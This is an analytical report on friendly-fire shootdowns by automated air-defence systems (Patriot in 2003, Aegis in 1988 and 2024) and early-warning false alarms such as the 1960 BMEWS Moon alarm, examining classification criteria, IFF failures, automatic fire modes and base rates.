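Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Shortly before 3 a.m. local time, the pilot had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their display indicating an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF challenge and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the interceptor killed both airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams.

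FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the crew were monitoring up to 50 tracks at the time and had engaged a real Iraqi ballistic missile the day before.

The crew followed their rules of engagement. US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). Its officials attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder. The RAF Board listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, most of which concerned Patriot or how the Americans used it. Each side had an interest in where the blame fell, but the Board's account is more useful because the Board explained its reasoning and also found fault with the Tornado.

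### Criteria for every anti-radiation missile in the world

Patriot's software identified an anti-radiation missile by its flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The programmers had based these criteria on the many different anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so the criteria were "very broad". The Tornado met them as it began its descent. The Board concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. A senior RAF source told FlightGlobal that many coalition aircraft could have met the criteria.

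Broad criteria help protect Patriot crews. The Army may send a battery anywhere, and a crew whose software fails to recognise an unfamiliar missile may lose their radar and their lives. But each type of missile added to the criteria also makes them match more of the ways in which a friendly aircraft might fly. In 2003, the criteria covered missiles that Iraq was not known to have, and this put coalition pilots at greater risk. The Board did not explain whether narrowing the criteria would have required only a change to stored values or a new software release, so it is hard to say how quickly the Army could have fixed the problem before the invasion.

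The label determined which rules of engagement applied. The battery had no authority to engage an unknown aircraft, but because the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, the crew could fire in self-defence without asking anyone. The Board criticised the rules because they contained no check that would catch a mislabelled friendly aircraft.

The Board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew had no way of knowing this, and the Army had taught them to fire early.

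### Why nothing else identified the aircraft

Broad criteria are less dangerous if friendly aircraft can reliably identify themselves. A valid encrypted (Mode 4) reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. The ground crew had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 before engine start and found it working, but the Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during the mission. The Board thought a power supply failure was the most likely explanation. Some failures of this kind triggered no cockpit warning, so the airmen did not know to follow the procedures for returning without IFF.

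The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The Board counted this as a contributory factor, but the missing codes may have made no difference. If a power failure disabled the whole transponder, it could not have replied in Mode 1 either.

The Patriot crew also could not easily ask anyone else to identify the aircraft. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The Board thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. It also criticised the route. The Tornado flew at the published speed and height for a return to Ali Al Salem, but that procedure did not account for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

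### An F-16 fires back

Two days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot battery locked its radar onto a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf, Iraq, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. (FlightGlobal dates the incident a day later.) The pilot fired a missile at the battery. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

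In this incident, the pilot's misidentification led to a launch. The public accounts do not explain why the battery locked on or how the software had classified the F-16, so the incident provides little evidence about Patriot's classification criteria. It shows that the poor exchange of information between Patriot batteries and coalition aircraft endangered people on the ground too.

### Launchers on standby

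After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a "second look" before Patriot fired again. According to Hawley, who later studied the shootdowns for the Army, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The software could still detect, classify and select targets, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready status.

Shortly after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. A Patriot battery near Karbala reported an incoming Iraqi missile to its command centre, which designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front line, reported the same thing and calculated that it was itself the target. The tactical director, the officer in charge of engagements at the command centre, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready."

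According to Hawley, the tactical director only wanted to prepare for an engagement when he or she ordered a launcher made ready. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the software had already selected a target and needed only a ready launcher to fire. Once the order was carried out, the software fired two interceptors, which destroyed the F/A-18.

If the batteries had been in semi-automatic mode, the same order would have readied the launchers but still required an operator to authorise the shot, as the tactical director wanted. By combining automatic mode with standby launchers, commanders had moved the human decision to fire to an earlier order that sounded like a preparation. Hawley thinks the tactical director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. A safeguard that depends on everyone remembering a mode setting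 is fragile, especially when commanders introduce it during a war.

Press accounts of the order differ slightly. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News quotes Central Command's summary, according to which the centre violated procedures by ordering the battery "to launch status". Central Command's wording fits Hawley's explanation better.

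An Army board later recommended reprimanding the tactical director, saying there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptors in flight. Hawley considers this judgement hindsight bias. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### What did the radars detect?

Central Command's summary describes the crews as mistaking the F/A-18 itself for a missile, without explaining how. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a report for the Army Research Laboratory, also describes the aircraft as misclassified. But in his 2017 account, Hawley writes that electromagnetic interference with the radar caused the software to generate a false track where there was no object. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. In this account, the seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on the nearby F/A-18.

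Theodore Postol, the MIT professor who had disputed Patriot's success in 1991, suggested a mechanism that would explain both versions. A radar measures distance by timing how long a pulse takes to travel to an object and back. In Postol's *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, two similar radars illuminate the same aircraft. The first radar receives its own echo, and then an echo of the second radar's pulse a moment later. It interprets the late echo as another object, further away in the same direction. If the delay is 0.1 milliseconds, then:

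extra distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2 = 300,000 km/s × 0.0001 s ÷ 2 = 15 km

Postol calculated that, at certain aircraft altitudes and distances between the radars, this "ghost" would appear to have the height, speed and rate of descent of a short-range ballistic missile.

Postol's idea has some support in *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a report by a Texas television journalist who had been embedded with the battalion. Riggs cites unnamed sources who said that the command centre's display showed a missile and a second object marked "unknown", which is how a ghost and a real aircraft might appear. But Postol called his idea a guess, and nobody can check it against data from that night because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders were working. A lack of recorded data had also hampered the investigation at Dhahran twelve years earlier.

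The second battery's report made the crews and the command centre "increasingly confident", in Central Command's words, that they were all detecting the same hostile missile. Two reports are strong evidence if their errors are independent. If each battery wrongly reports a missile once in 10,000 cases, both will do so by coincidence only once in 100 million. But if the same interference affects both radars, the second report adds almost no evidence. If Postol is right, it could even be misleading, because the second radar's pulses may have helped to create the track that it seemed to confirm.

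Riggs's sources say that the display at a third battery, about 100 miles further south, reclassified the other F/A-18 in White's flight from an unknown object to a ballistic missile, and that the crew received orders to launch. The officers there had more time because they were further from the front. They examined the flight data, which would have shown whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, and held their fire. The battery that shot down White launched before anyone could make that check.

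### False tracks before the invasion

Patriot crews had been seeing false missile tracks for weeks. In Kuwait before the war, Riggs watched soldiers focus on what looked like an incoming ballistic missile until an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. One officer wrote daily reports about the false tracks, and Raytheon's trainer could not get the system to reproduce them for crews to practise on.

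A battery in Jordan had similar problems before the invasion. The Army acknowledged in an internal report, which it posted on its website by mistake, that nobody had passed this experience on to the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

On the third day of the war, about 12 hours before the first shootdown, that of the Tornado, a battery in automatic mode fired at a target that did not exist. Military.com's *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004) quotes the battle log: "Missile fired before they could override." The missile hit nobody, but the incident was a warning about automatic mode.

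The Army had even earlier evidence. Hawley found that Patriot had misclassified tracks in a series of operational tests. Later software upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and crews' training and procedures did not cover it. So some people in the Army and at Raytheon knew that the software confused aircraft with missiles while the operators were learning to trust it.

### The Defense Science Board's three shortfalls

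The Defense Science Board's task force on Patriot worked from August 2003 to June 2004. It judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. On the shootdowns, the task force warned that it often had too little data to establish the exact causes, but it identified three shortfalls.

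The task force first addressed Mode 4, the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which had "performed very poorly". This did not surprise the task force, because many training exercises had shown the same thing, but the task force was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a lasting repair. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and there were some 60 Patriot fire units, so the units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If every unit had observed every sortie once, there would have been about 2.5 million observations, and a one-in-a-million error would have happened two or three times. The task force wanted Mode 4 repaired and extra protection added, such as safe corridors for returning aircraft.

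The next problem was a lack of shared awareness between air defence systems. Patriot, Aegis ships and AWACS radar aircraft did not routinely exchange data or agree on which track was which, though military planners tended to assume they did. The task force found that the necessary links and software were "simply not there". A Patriot battery could be connected only to its battalion headquarters, and sometimes that connection was weak.

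The last shortfall was in Patriot's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software, which seemed "a poor match" to the conditions of the war. The system was largely automatic and its operators had learned to trust it. The task force thought this design would be needed under heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every ballistic missile Patriot engaged. The task force recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

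The task force did not say it had ranked the three by importance, so their order is weak evidence of which mattered most. Its count of fire units is approximate. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) gives 41 American and 13 coalition batteries, 54 in all. The approximation does not affect the argument, which depends on the very large number of friendly flights.

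### One classifier in two wars

To illustrate the effect of those flights, suppose the software recognises every real missile but wrongly classifies a friendly aircraft as a missile once in 10,000 sorties. Nobody has published the real error rate.

| | Iraq, 2003 | Imaginary heavy missile attack |
|---|---|---|
| Real missiles | 9 | 900 |
| Friendly sorties | 41,000 | 410 |
| Expected false alarms | 4.1 | 0.041 |
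| Share of missile alarms that are false | 31% | 0.005% |

The classifier is identical in both columns. In the imaginary heavy attack, a crew could fire at every alarm and almost certainly never hit a friendly aircraft, but in Iraq nearly one alarm in three would be for a friendly aircraft. An engineer who tested the software against the heavy attack could therefore accurately report excellent results for that attack.

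The nine missiles are only those that Patriot engaged. Boese reports in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* that crews did not engage another six Iraqi missiles because of where they would land. Including these six would lower the false share to about 21%.

The actual record for shots fired was in the same range. Hawley counts 11 engagements by American units, of which two (18%) were of friendly aircraft. That total evidently omits the shot at a nonexistent target on the third day. The record for alarms was probably far worse. Riggs writes of hundreds of false missile tracks, and with nine real missiles, even 200 false tracks would mean that 96% of the alarms were false. The crews evidently disregarded most of the alarms.

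Whether to shoot, however, depends on the harm each error would do as well as on the base rate. With nine real missiles for every 4.1 false alarms, firing at every alarm would minimise the expected harm unless shooting down a friendly aircraft were more than about twice as bad as letting a missile through. The crews near Karbala had heard intelligence briefings that predicted heavy missile attacks with chemical warheads, so they had reason to think that missing a missile would be much worse than shooting down a friendly aircraft. The base rate does show that a further check is valuable if there is time for one, and the third battery's officers needed only to look at the target's flight data.

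The argument is stronger for anti-radiation missiles. None of the 11 engagements Hawley lists was against a real one. Nine were against ballistic missiles, one was against the F/A-18, and one was against the Tornado, which Patriot had misclassified as an anti-radiation missile.

### How much of the blame belongs to old assumptions?

Several causes had to occur together, so it would be wrong to give each one a percentage. A working transponder would have saved the Tornado, and tighter criteria might have saved it even with the transponder broken. In May 2004, Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

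The evidence of a mismatch is good for the Tornado, because the Board of Inquiry named the criteria as a contributory factor and explained what was wrong with them. Those criteria were meant for the whole world and would have been too broad for Iraq even when new, so "outdated" is not quite the right word for them. The older assumption concerned IFF. The software treated a missing reply as a sign of a hostile missile, which makes sense only if friendly aircraft nearly always reply. If 1% of the 41,000 sorties had a silent transponder (another illustrative figure), 410 friendly flights would not have replied. The Tornado's power failure was an equipment fault, but the people responsible for the system chose to rely on IFF even after many exercises had shown it to be unreliable.

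The isolation of the battery that shot down the Tornado had less to do with software, since the equipment to connect it existed and was in transit. But better connections between Patriot batteries would not have been enough. In the F/A-18 case, the batteries were connected and confirmed each other's mistake. A report from a different kind of sensor, such as an AWACS aircraft that had followed White's flight, would have been more valuable than one from another Patriot radar.

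The immediate cause of the F/A-18 shootdown was an order that apparently had an effect the tactical director did not intend. Automatic mode turned that order into a launch. Hawley traces this mode to a system built for nuclear war, so an old assumption about the environment did play a part. But commanders chose not to use semi-automatic mode that night, which would have required no change to the code. The origin of the false track remains uncertain. Even if overlapping radars caused it, Patriot's designers may still have expected overlap, since the Army's 1987 manual called for at least three batteries to track the same jammer.

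Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that if crews could not tell a missile from an aircraft, they needed "much more restrictive rules of engagement". After the second shootdown, the Air Force imposed such rules and denied Patriot units the authority to fire even in self-defence. This protected aircraft immediately and required no new software. If Iraq had launched more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, the batteries would have had too little time to get permission to fire, but it launched none.

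## Did designing Aegis for the open ocean contribute to the shootdowns of 1988 and 2024?

US Navy crews have also shot down the wrong aircraft using the Aegis ship combat system. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea; both crew members ejected and survived. The ship's captain decided to fire in each case, whereas Patriot's software fired by itself on 2 April 2003 once a launcher was ready.

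The open-ocean design probably contributed to the 1988 shootdown. The 2024 shootdown was mainly a result of faulty equipment and poor preparation.

### What the Navy built Aegis for

Rochlin (1990) writes in *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes* that US warships of the period, including Aegis cruisers such as *Vincennes*, were designed and armed, and their crews trained, for "blue water", the open ocean. Rochlin, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had watched officers run air defence exercises aboard American carriers.

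Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official inquiry into the 1988 shootdown, wrote in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) that the Navy had designed its tools for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones mainly for the open ocean. Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior US military officer, added that the main strengths of Aegis were its long-range radar, its speed and its ability to track many targets at once. A fleet needs these against a massed missile attack, but Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type.

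Both officers wrote after the shootdown, so their statements are weaker evidence than a design specification would be. However, their admissions about the system's limits are more credible because they were otherwise defending it.

### What changes near a coast

Far from land, most aircraft near a carrier group either belong to it or are searching for it. Eighteen commercial air routes crossed the Persian Gulf in 1988, covering at least half of its navigable waters. One air traffic control centre, in Oman, handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in one week. Iranian military aircraft sometimes flew along the civilian routes and used civilian IFF codes, so neither the route nor the code proved that an aircraft was harmless.

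A nearby airfield also reduces the warning time. While *Vincennes* was tracking the airliner, it was also tracking an aircraft 110 nautical miles away. At 380 knots, an aircraft first detected at that distance would take almost 16 minutes to come within 10 nautical miles of the ship. The Iranian airliner first appeared on radar at 47 nautical miles, just after take-off, and came within 10 nautical miles in about seven minutes. A more powerful radar would not have given the crew more warning, because the runway was so close.

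The Navy still had good reason to send the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* to the Gulf. Iran had Silkworm anti-ship missiles on the coast that could reach a ship within seconds of launch, and Crowe considered an Aegis cruiser the most capable ship against them. *Vincennes* was there because it could respond quickly to missiles, but its crew also had to identify airliners.

### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

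The crew had reasons to be nervous. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate *Stark* with missiles, killing 37 sailors. The Navy then forced out the captain for failing to defend his ship, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Room for Error in Navy's Mission*. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used, and US intelligence had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend.

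On the morning of 3 July, *Vincennes* and another American ship were fighting Iranian gunboats. One of *Vincennes*'s guns jammed, and an officer ordered a hard turn at 30 knots so that the other gun could fire. Books and loose equipment fell around the combat information center, the room from which officers control the ship's weapons.

Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 10:17 local time, 27 minutes late. The Airbus A300 climbed normally along an airway 20 nautical miles wide, and its transponder sent a civilian code throughout the flight. An operator on *Vincennes* labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy". Another checked the list of commercial flights but missed the entry for Flight 655.

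The crew broadcast several warnings on the military and civilian distress frequencies. An airliner would not normally listen to the military one, and the pilot was probably too busy talking to air traffic controllers to monitor the civilian one. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were for. One officer jumped up and told Captain Will Rogers that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised his hand in acknowledgement.

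Rogers had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but waited, partly because his crew had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. At 10:24, with the aircraft about 10 nautical miles away, he fired two missiles.

### An IFF reply from the wrong aircraft

The crew called the airliner an F-14 because of one IFF reading. Any aircraft can reply in Mode 3, but only military aircraft use Mode 2. The ship's identification supervisor saw a Mode 2 reply with the code 1100, which the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s, and announced it to the others.

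Fogarty's technical team concluded that the reply had probably come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The supervisor had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. His control unit accepted IFF replies only from inside a range gate. The gate did not follow the selected aircraft, so it stayed near the airfield while the airliner flew towards the ship. That day's atmospheric conditions carried radio signals unusually far, so a reply from the airfield could have reached the ship.

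The ship's main computers matched IFF replies to tracks automatically, and they recorded only the airliner's civilian code. The supervisor was using a separate unit that required him to move the gate by hand, which is easier to forget during a gun battle. Forgetting would also have mattered less on the open ocean, where no row of parked military aircraft would have been inside the gate.

Crowe thought the F-14 label made little difference, since the crew would have kept treating the aircraft as a possible enemy without it. This seems to understate the label's effect. Because of it, several people in the room believed the aircraft was an F-14, and the crew addressed some of their warnings to an "Iranian F-14". They also had a reason to dismiss the officer who suggested it was an airliner.

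### A track number that moved to another aircraft

Aegis gives each tracked object a number, which ships can share over a data link. *Vincennes* first reported the airliner as track 4474, but its number soon changed to 4131. By 10:22, the number 4474 was assigned to a different aircraft, 110 nautical miles away. Anybody who still called up 4474 would have seen the other aircraft's height and speed.

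The ship's recordings show that one operator called up track 4474, the distant aircraft, for five seconds at 10:22. That aircraft was flying at 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the airliner's speed as 445 or 450 knots, although it was about 380. The similarity suggests that some of their wrong information came from the distant aircraft. The altitudes match less closely, since the distant aircraft was at 11,900 feet and the crew remembered about 7,800.

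Fogarty ruled out one version of this problem because he found no case of two aircraft sharing the airliner's number on the data link. But somebody may simply have looked up the old number. That question remains open because technicians could not recover what Rogers and his senior air defence adviser had selected on their consoles.

### Altitude without a trend

Some of the crew reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but it was climbing until the missiles hit it. The table compares the ship's recordings with what crew members told the inquiry.

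| Distance from *Vincennes* (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | Altitude that crew members remembered (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 or 11,000 |
| 10 (launch) | 12,950 | From 6,000 to 10,000 |
| 8 (impact) | 13,500 | 7,000 |

The large displays in front of Rogers could not show altitude. Somebody had to read it from a smaller console screen, in a list that also included course, speed and bearing. The screen gave only the current altitude, so an operator had to remember an earlier number and compare the two to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

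Fogarty suggested that the petty officer who made most of the reports had confused altitude with distance, which really was falling, or had read out distances that others took for altitudes. Navy medical specialists thought he might have unconsciously fitted the data to his belief that an F-14 was attacking, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The crew's memories are also unreliable. For example, 7,800 feet was the airliner's true altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell towards the sea.

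Nobody has shown that the designers left out the altitude trend because they were designing for the open ocean. But the trend is particularly useful near an airfield, where an airliner that has just taken off will be climbing. Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft in the Gulf was not hostile.

### Did the system work?

Fogarty concluded that Aegis "functioned as designed". Its computers had the correct altitude and IFF code, and he thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computers alone. This was the reverse of automation bias, because the crew believed each other's mistaken reports instead of the system's correct data. Fogarty still judged that Rogers had acted prudently on what his crew told him, and recommended no disciplinary action.

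Rogers's superiors disagreed about which errors mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the false report of a descent might have been decisive. He wanted to censure Rogers's air defence adviser, who could have checked the report by glancing at his own screen. Crowe doubted that the report had been decisive, because an unidentified aircraft was still approaching and not answering. The Secretary of Defense sided with Crowe and had the censure withdrawn.

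Rochlin calls the claim that Aegis worked correctly "perhaps the most misleading statement of all". In his view, the weapon system includes the ship, the crew and the equipment, so if together they destroy an airliner, the system has failed. He also rejects stress as an excuse, because he thinks combat is always stressful and confusing and designers should plan for that. Ding (2024) similarly argues that in four military accidents, including this one, choices by procurement officials and contractors "set end-users up to fail".

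Rochlin's main evidence comes from the frigate *Sides*, about 18 nautical miles away, whose crew tracked the same aircraft with simpler equipment. Its captain judged the aircraft harmless and turned his attention elsewhere shortly before *Vincennes* fired. Rochlin concludes that the low-technology *Sides*, unlike the high-technology *Vincennes*, provided the means to identify the aircraft correctly.

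This comparison is weaker than it looks. The aircraft was heading straight for *Vincennes* but flying past *Sides*, which was not fighting gunboats. Two men on *Sides* recognised a probable airliner, but the officer they say they told did not remember hearing it. The captain of *Sides* told the inquiry that he had considered how close the aircraft would come, an F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the absence of radar signals and past experience. He may therefore have decided that even an F-14 was not a threat to him, without identifying the aircraft as an airliner. Rochlin acknowledges that *Sides* was under less pressure.

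The official account and Rochlin's are closer than they first appear. Fogarty recommended letting crews show altitude on the large displays, finding a way to make the IFF gate follow the selected aircraft, and training them among real or simulated airliners. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the Secretary of Defense announced that the Navy would modify the displays. These changes would have made little sense if the crew had been the only problem.

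### The same crew on the open ocean

If *Vincennes* had been escorting a carrier in mid-ocean, the same crew would have been much less likely to shoot down an airliner. They would probably have had more time to check its altitude, and it would probably have been at cruising height. The misleading IFF reply would have been unlikely without a military airfield nearby.

The crew could still have confused two track numbers or misread a screen. In a massed attack, with many more tracks to follow, such errors might have been more common. But most unidentified aircraft closing on the ship would have been hostile, so the errors would less often have led the crew to fire on an aircraft that wasn't.

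The base rate in the Gulf was very different. From 2 June to 2 July 1988, US ships in the region challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. Iranian military aircraft received 125 of these challenges and airliners only two, so Rogers had some reason to think a challenged aircraft was military. However, the last confirmed Iranian air attack on shipping had been on 2 February, so apparently none of those 125 challenges involved an aircraft that went on to attack a ship. Even a real F-14 would usually have been harmless. The risk was higher on 3 July because of the gunboat battle, and Iranian fighters had flown during an earlier battle in April.

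Some of the causes had little to do with the design. *Vincennes* left for the Gulf at short notice and missed two of the usual preparatory exercises. Rogers had also reorganised his air defence team, leaving a less experienced officer in a position that should have provided a second check. A better-prepared crew might have compensated for the mismatch between the design and conditions in the Gulf.

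By 1988, Aegis had been at sea for only five years. Its design assumptions stopped fitting because the Navy sent the ship somewhere other than the open ocean, not because they had aged.

### *Gettysburg* and the returning jets

In December 2024, *Gettysburg* was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* and the ships around it, the job the Navy had designed Aegis cruisers to do. The Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, were attacking with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. A US official told TWZ that the carrier's group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones around the time of the incident (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*).

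The Navy released its 152-page investigation, with many redactions, in December 2025. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and an Air Force Times report quote it at length.

*Truman* had launched strikes on Yemen that evening, and the Houthis responded sooner than the crew of *Gettysburg* expected. Commanders then reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships, which surprised the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges. When the jets came back, people on *Gettysburg* believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. Two F/A-18s appeared on their screens as "unknown", and the crew mistook them for cruise missiles.

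*Gettysburg* fired two missiles in about a minute. The crew of the first jet saw one turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The second jet's pilot switched on the afterburners, and the other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. The investigators found that the ship's crew had also targeted a third jet but not fired at it.

Even after someone radioed "Stop shooting at us," the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

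### Equipment that could have identified the jets

*Gettysburg* had two main ways to recognise American aircraft automatically, and both had been unreliable for weeks. Crew members told the investigators that IFF failed intermittently in several ways. Sometimes the screens showed old replies, or did not show replies in Mode 5, a newer encrypted form of IFF. At other times the system failed to match replies with the radar tracks that ships share.

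The other method was Link 16, the data link that aircraft and ships use to exchange their positions. It failed for about three hours that evening and returned roughly two hours before the shootdown. Even so, the investigators listed a problem with its position reports among the ship's deficiencies.

Radar coverage was also worse than usual. Because a helicopter was landing on *Gettysburg*, the crew had to reduce coverage from the ship's main radar until shortly before the launches. An E-2D radar aircraft should have provided a wider view, but its radar had a fault.

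The watch in the combat information center had changed while the jets were returning. According to The Washington Times (2025), the new operators did not know that IFF had malfunctioned. Their ignorance was dangerous because a missing reply is evidence only if the equipment is working. Suppose that 20% of the unknown objects approaching a ship are missiles, and that 99% of friendly aircraft answer a working IFF system. An object that does not answer then has about a 96% chance of being a missile. If IFF is broken, nobody answers, and the chance is still 20%. (These percentages are illustrations, not estimates for that night.)

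The Navy later found that other ships had the same problem with IFF and its links to other systems. A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had spent over $55 million since the incident correcting deficiencies in Aegis, a figure that appears to cover more than IFF. It is unclear from the public accounts whether an old design assumption or an ordinary software fault caused the IFF problem.

### Seven days out of 45

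*Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the rest of the strike group. The group had planned ten days of training together before the deployment, but a shortage of fuel supply ships cut this to two, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The cruiser's officers did not help plan the strikes on Yemen, and its watch team did not understand when or how the aircraft would return.

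The Navy's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), focuses mainly on this training gap. It attributes the misidentification to a lack of joint training, group cohesion and "forceful backup", meaning that colleagues did not challenge a mistake strongly enough. It does not mention Aegis or IFF. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failure contributed, although it also lists the IFF and radar faults. However, TWZ quotes the investigation itself, which includes IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances that led to the shootdown.

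The investigators still held Hodges responsible. They concluded that his decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him, and that he could have understood and reduced the problems with his equipment and crew. The Washington Times reports that "multiple data points" should have shown that the jets were friendly.

### The 2024 crew in the conditions Aegis was built for

The *Gettysburg* crew could easily have made the same mistake on the open ocean with the same faulty equipment and lack of preparation. A carrier's jets have to return to it wherever it is, so designers of its air defences must expect friendly aircraft close by. They also expected anti-ship cruise missiles, and a massed attack would have given the crew more objects to sort out with the same unreliable IFF and poor understanding of the flight plan.

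By contrast, the Red Sea shootdown would have been unlikely if IFF and Link 16 had been working properly and the watch had known when the jets were due. The main causes were therefore degraded equipment, poor preparation and a bad decision to fire, and there is little evidence that the open-ocean design caused it.

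## What have early-warning systems mistaken for attacks, and what have they filtered out?

An early-warning system warns commanders of incoming missiles or aircraft but does not fire weapons itself. In a nuclear crisis, commanders might respond to a warning by launching their own missiles. The system's radars and satellites also pick up birds, weather, other satellites and stray signals, so the software has to discard most detections before an operator sees them.

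Suppose a radar picks up 2,000 birds and patches of weather a day, all moving slower than 60 mph, and one balloon drifting at 40 mph. If the software discards everything below 100 mph, the operators see a clean screen and miss the balloon. If they lower the limit to 30 mph, they see the balloon along with perhaps 500 birds and storms. No speed limit will show only the balloon. The higher limit is better if nobody ever sends a balloon, but whoever chooses the setting has to guess whether someone will.

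Nuclear warning systems have a further difficulty, because they run all the time and watch for something that has never happened. A computer that checks the sky every ten seconds makes about 3.2 million checks a year, so an error rate of one in a million would produce about three false alarms a year. Even if the chance of a real attack were 1% a year, only about one alarm in 300 would be real. (These figures are illustrations.)

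### The Moon over Greenland

In the late 1950s the US Air Force began building the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), a chain of giant radars in Greenland, Alaska and England meant to give at least 15 minutes' warning of Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. The first site, at Thule in Greenland, began operating on 1 October 1960. Four days later the rising Moon set off an alarm at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian headquarters in Colorado. It was a level five alarm, the highest at the time, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Force study.

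Thule's radars swept two fan-shaped beams across the sky, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. A missile would climb through both, and the computer would use its positions to calculate where it would land. The Moon took 20 minutes to move from the lower beam to the upper one, whereas a Soviet missile's whole flight would have lasted only 33 to 46 minutes. The computer produced no impact predictions, so NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false.

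Ray does not explain how the Moon, nearly a quarter of a million miles away, could appear on a radar with a range of about 2,500 nautical miles. The software probably measured the echo's delay from the latest pulse instead of the one that produced the echo, which made the Moon appear to be within range. A radar pulse takes about 0.03 seconds to travel 2,500 nautical miles and back, but about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return, and by then the radar has sent many more pulses. Postol suggests that Patriot's false track in 2003 also involved a late echo that the radar matched to the wrong pulse.

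Popular accounts are more dramatic than official ones. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, writes that the signals indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes bombers poised on runways and a "frantic flap" across the continent. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*, a study for the Department of Defense, agree with Ray that the computer predicted no impact points. They add that Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, also treated the alarm as false. The missing impact predictions are a specific detail that would have made the staff doubt the alarm, though official historians may prefer a calm version.

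The failed assumption was that a strong echo in the radar's fans must come from something within its range. This was already wrong when the radar was built, because the Moon could return such an echo. In November 1957 the Air Force had asked for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but according to Scripps News' *That One Time The Moon Nearly Sparked Nuclear War*, the designers had not thought of the Moon.

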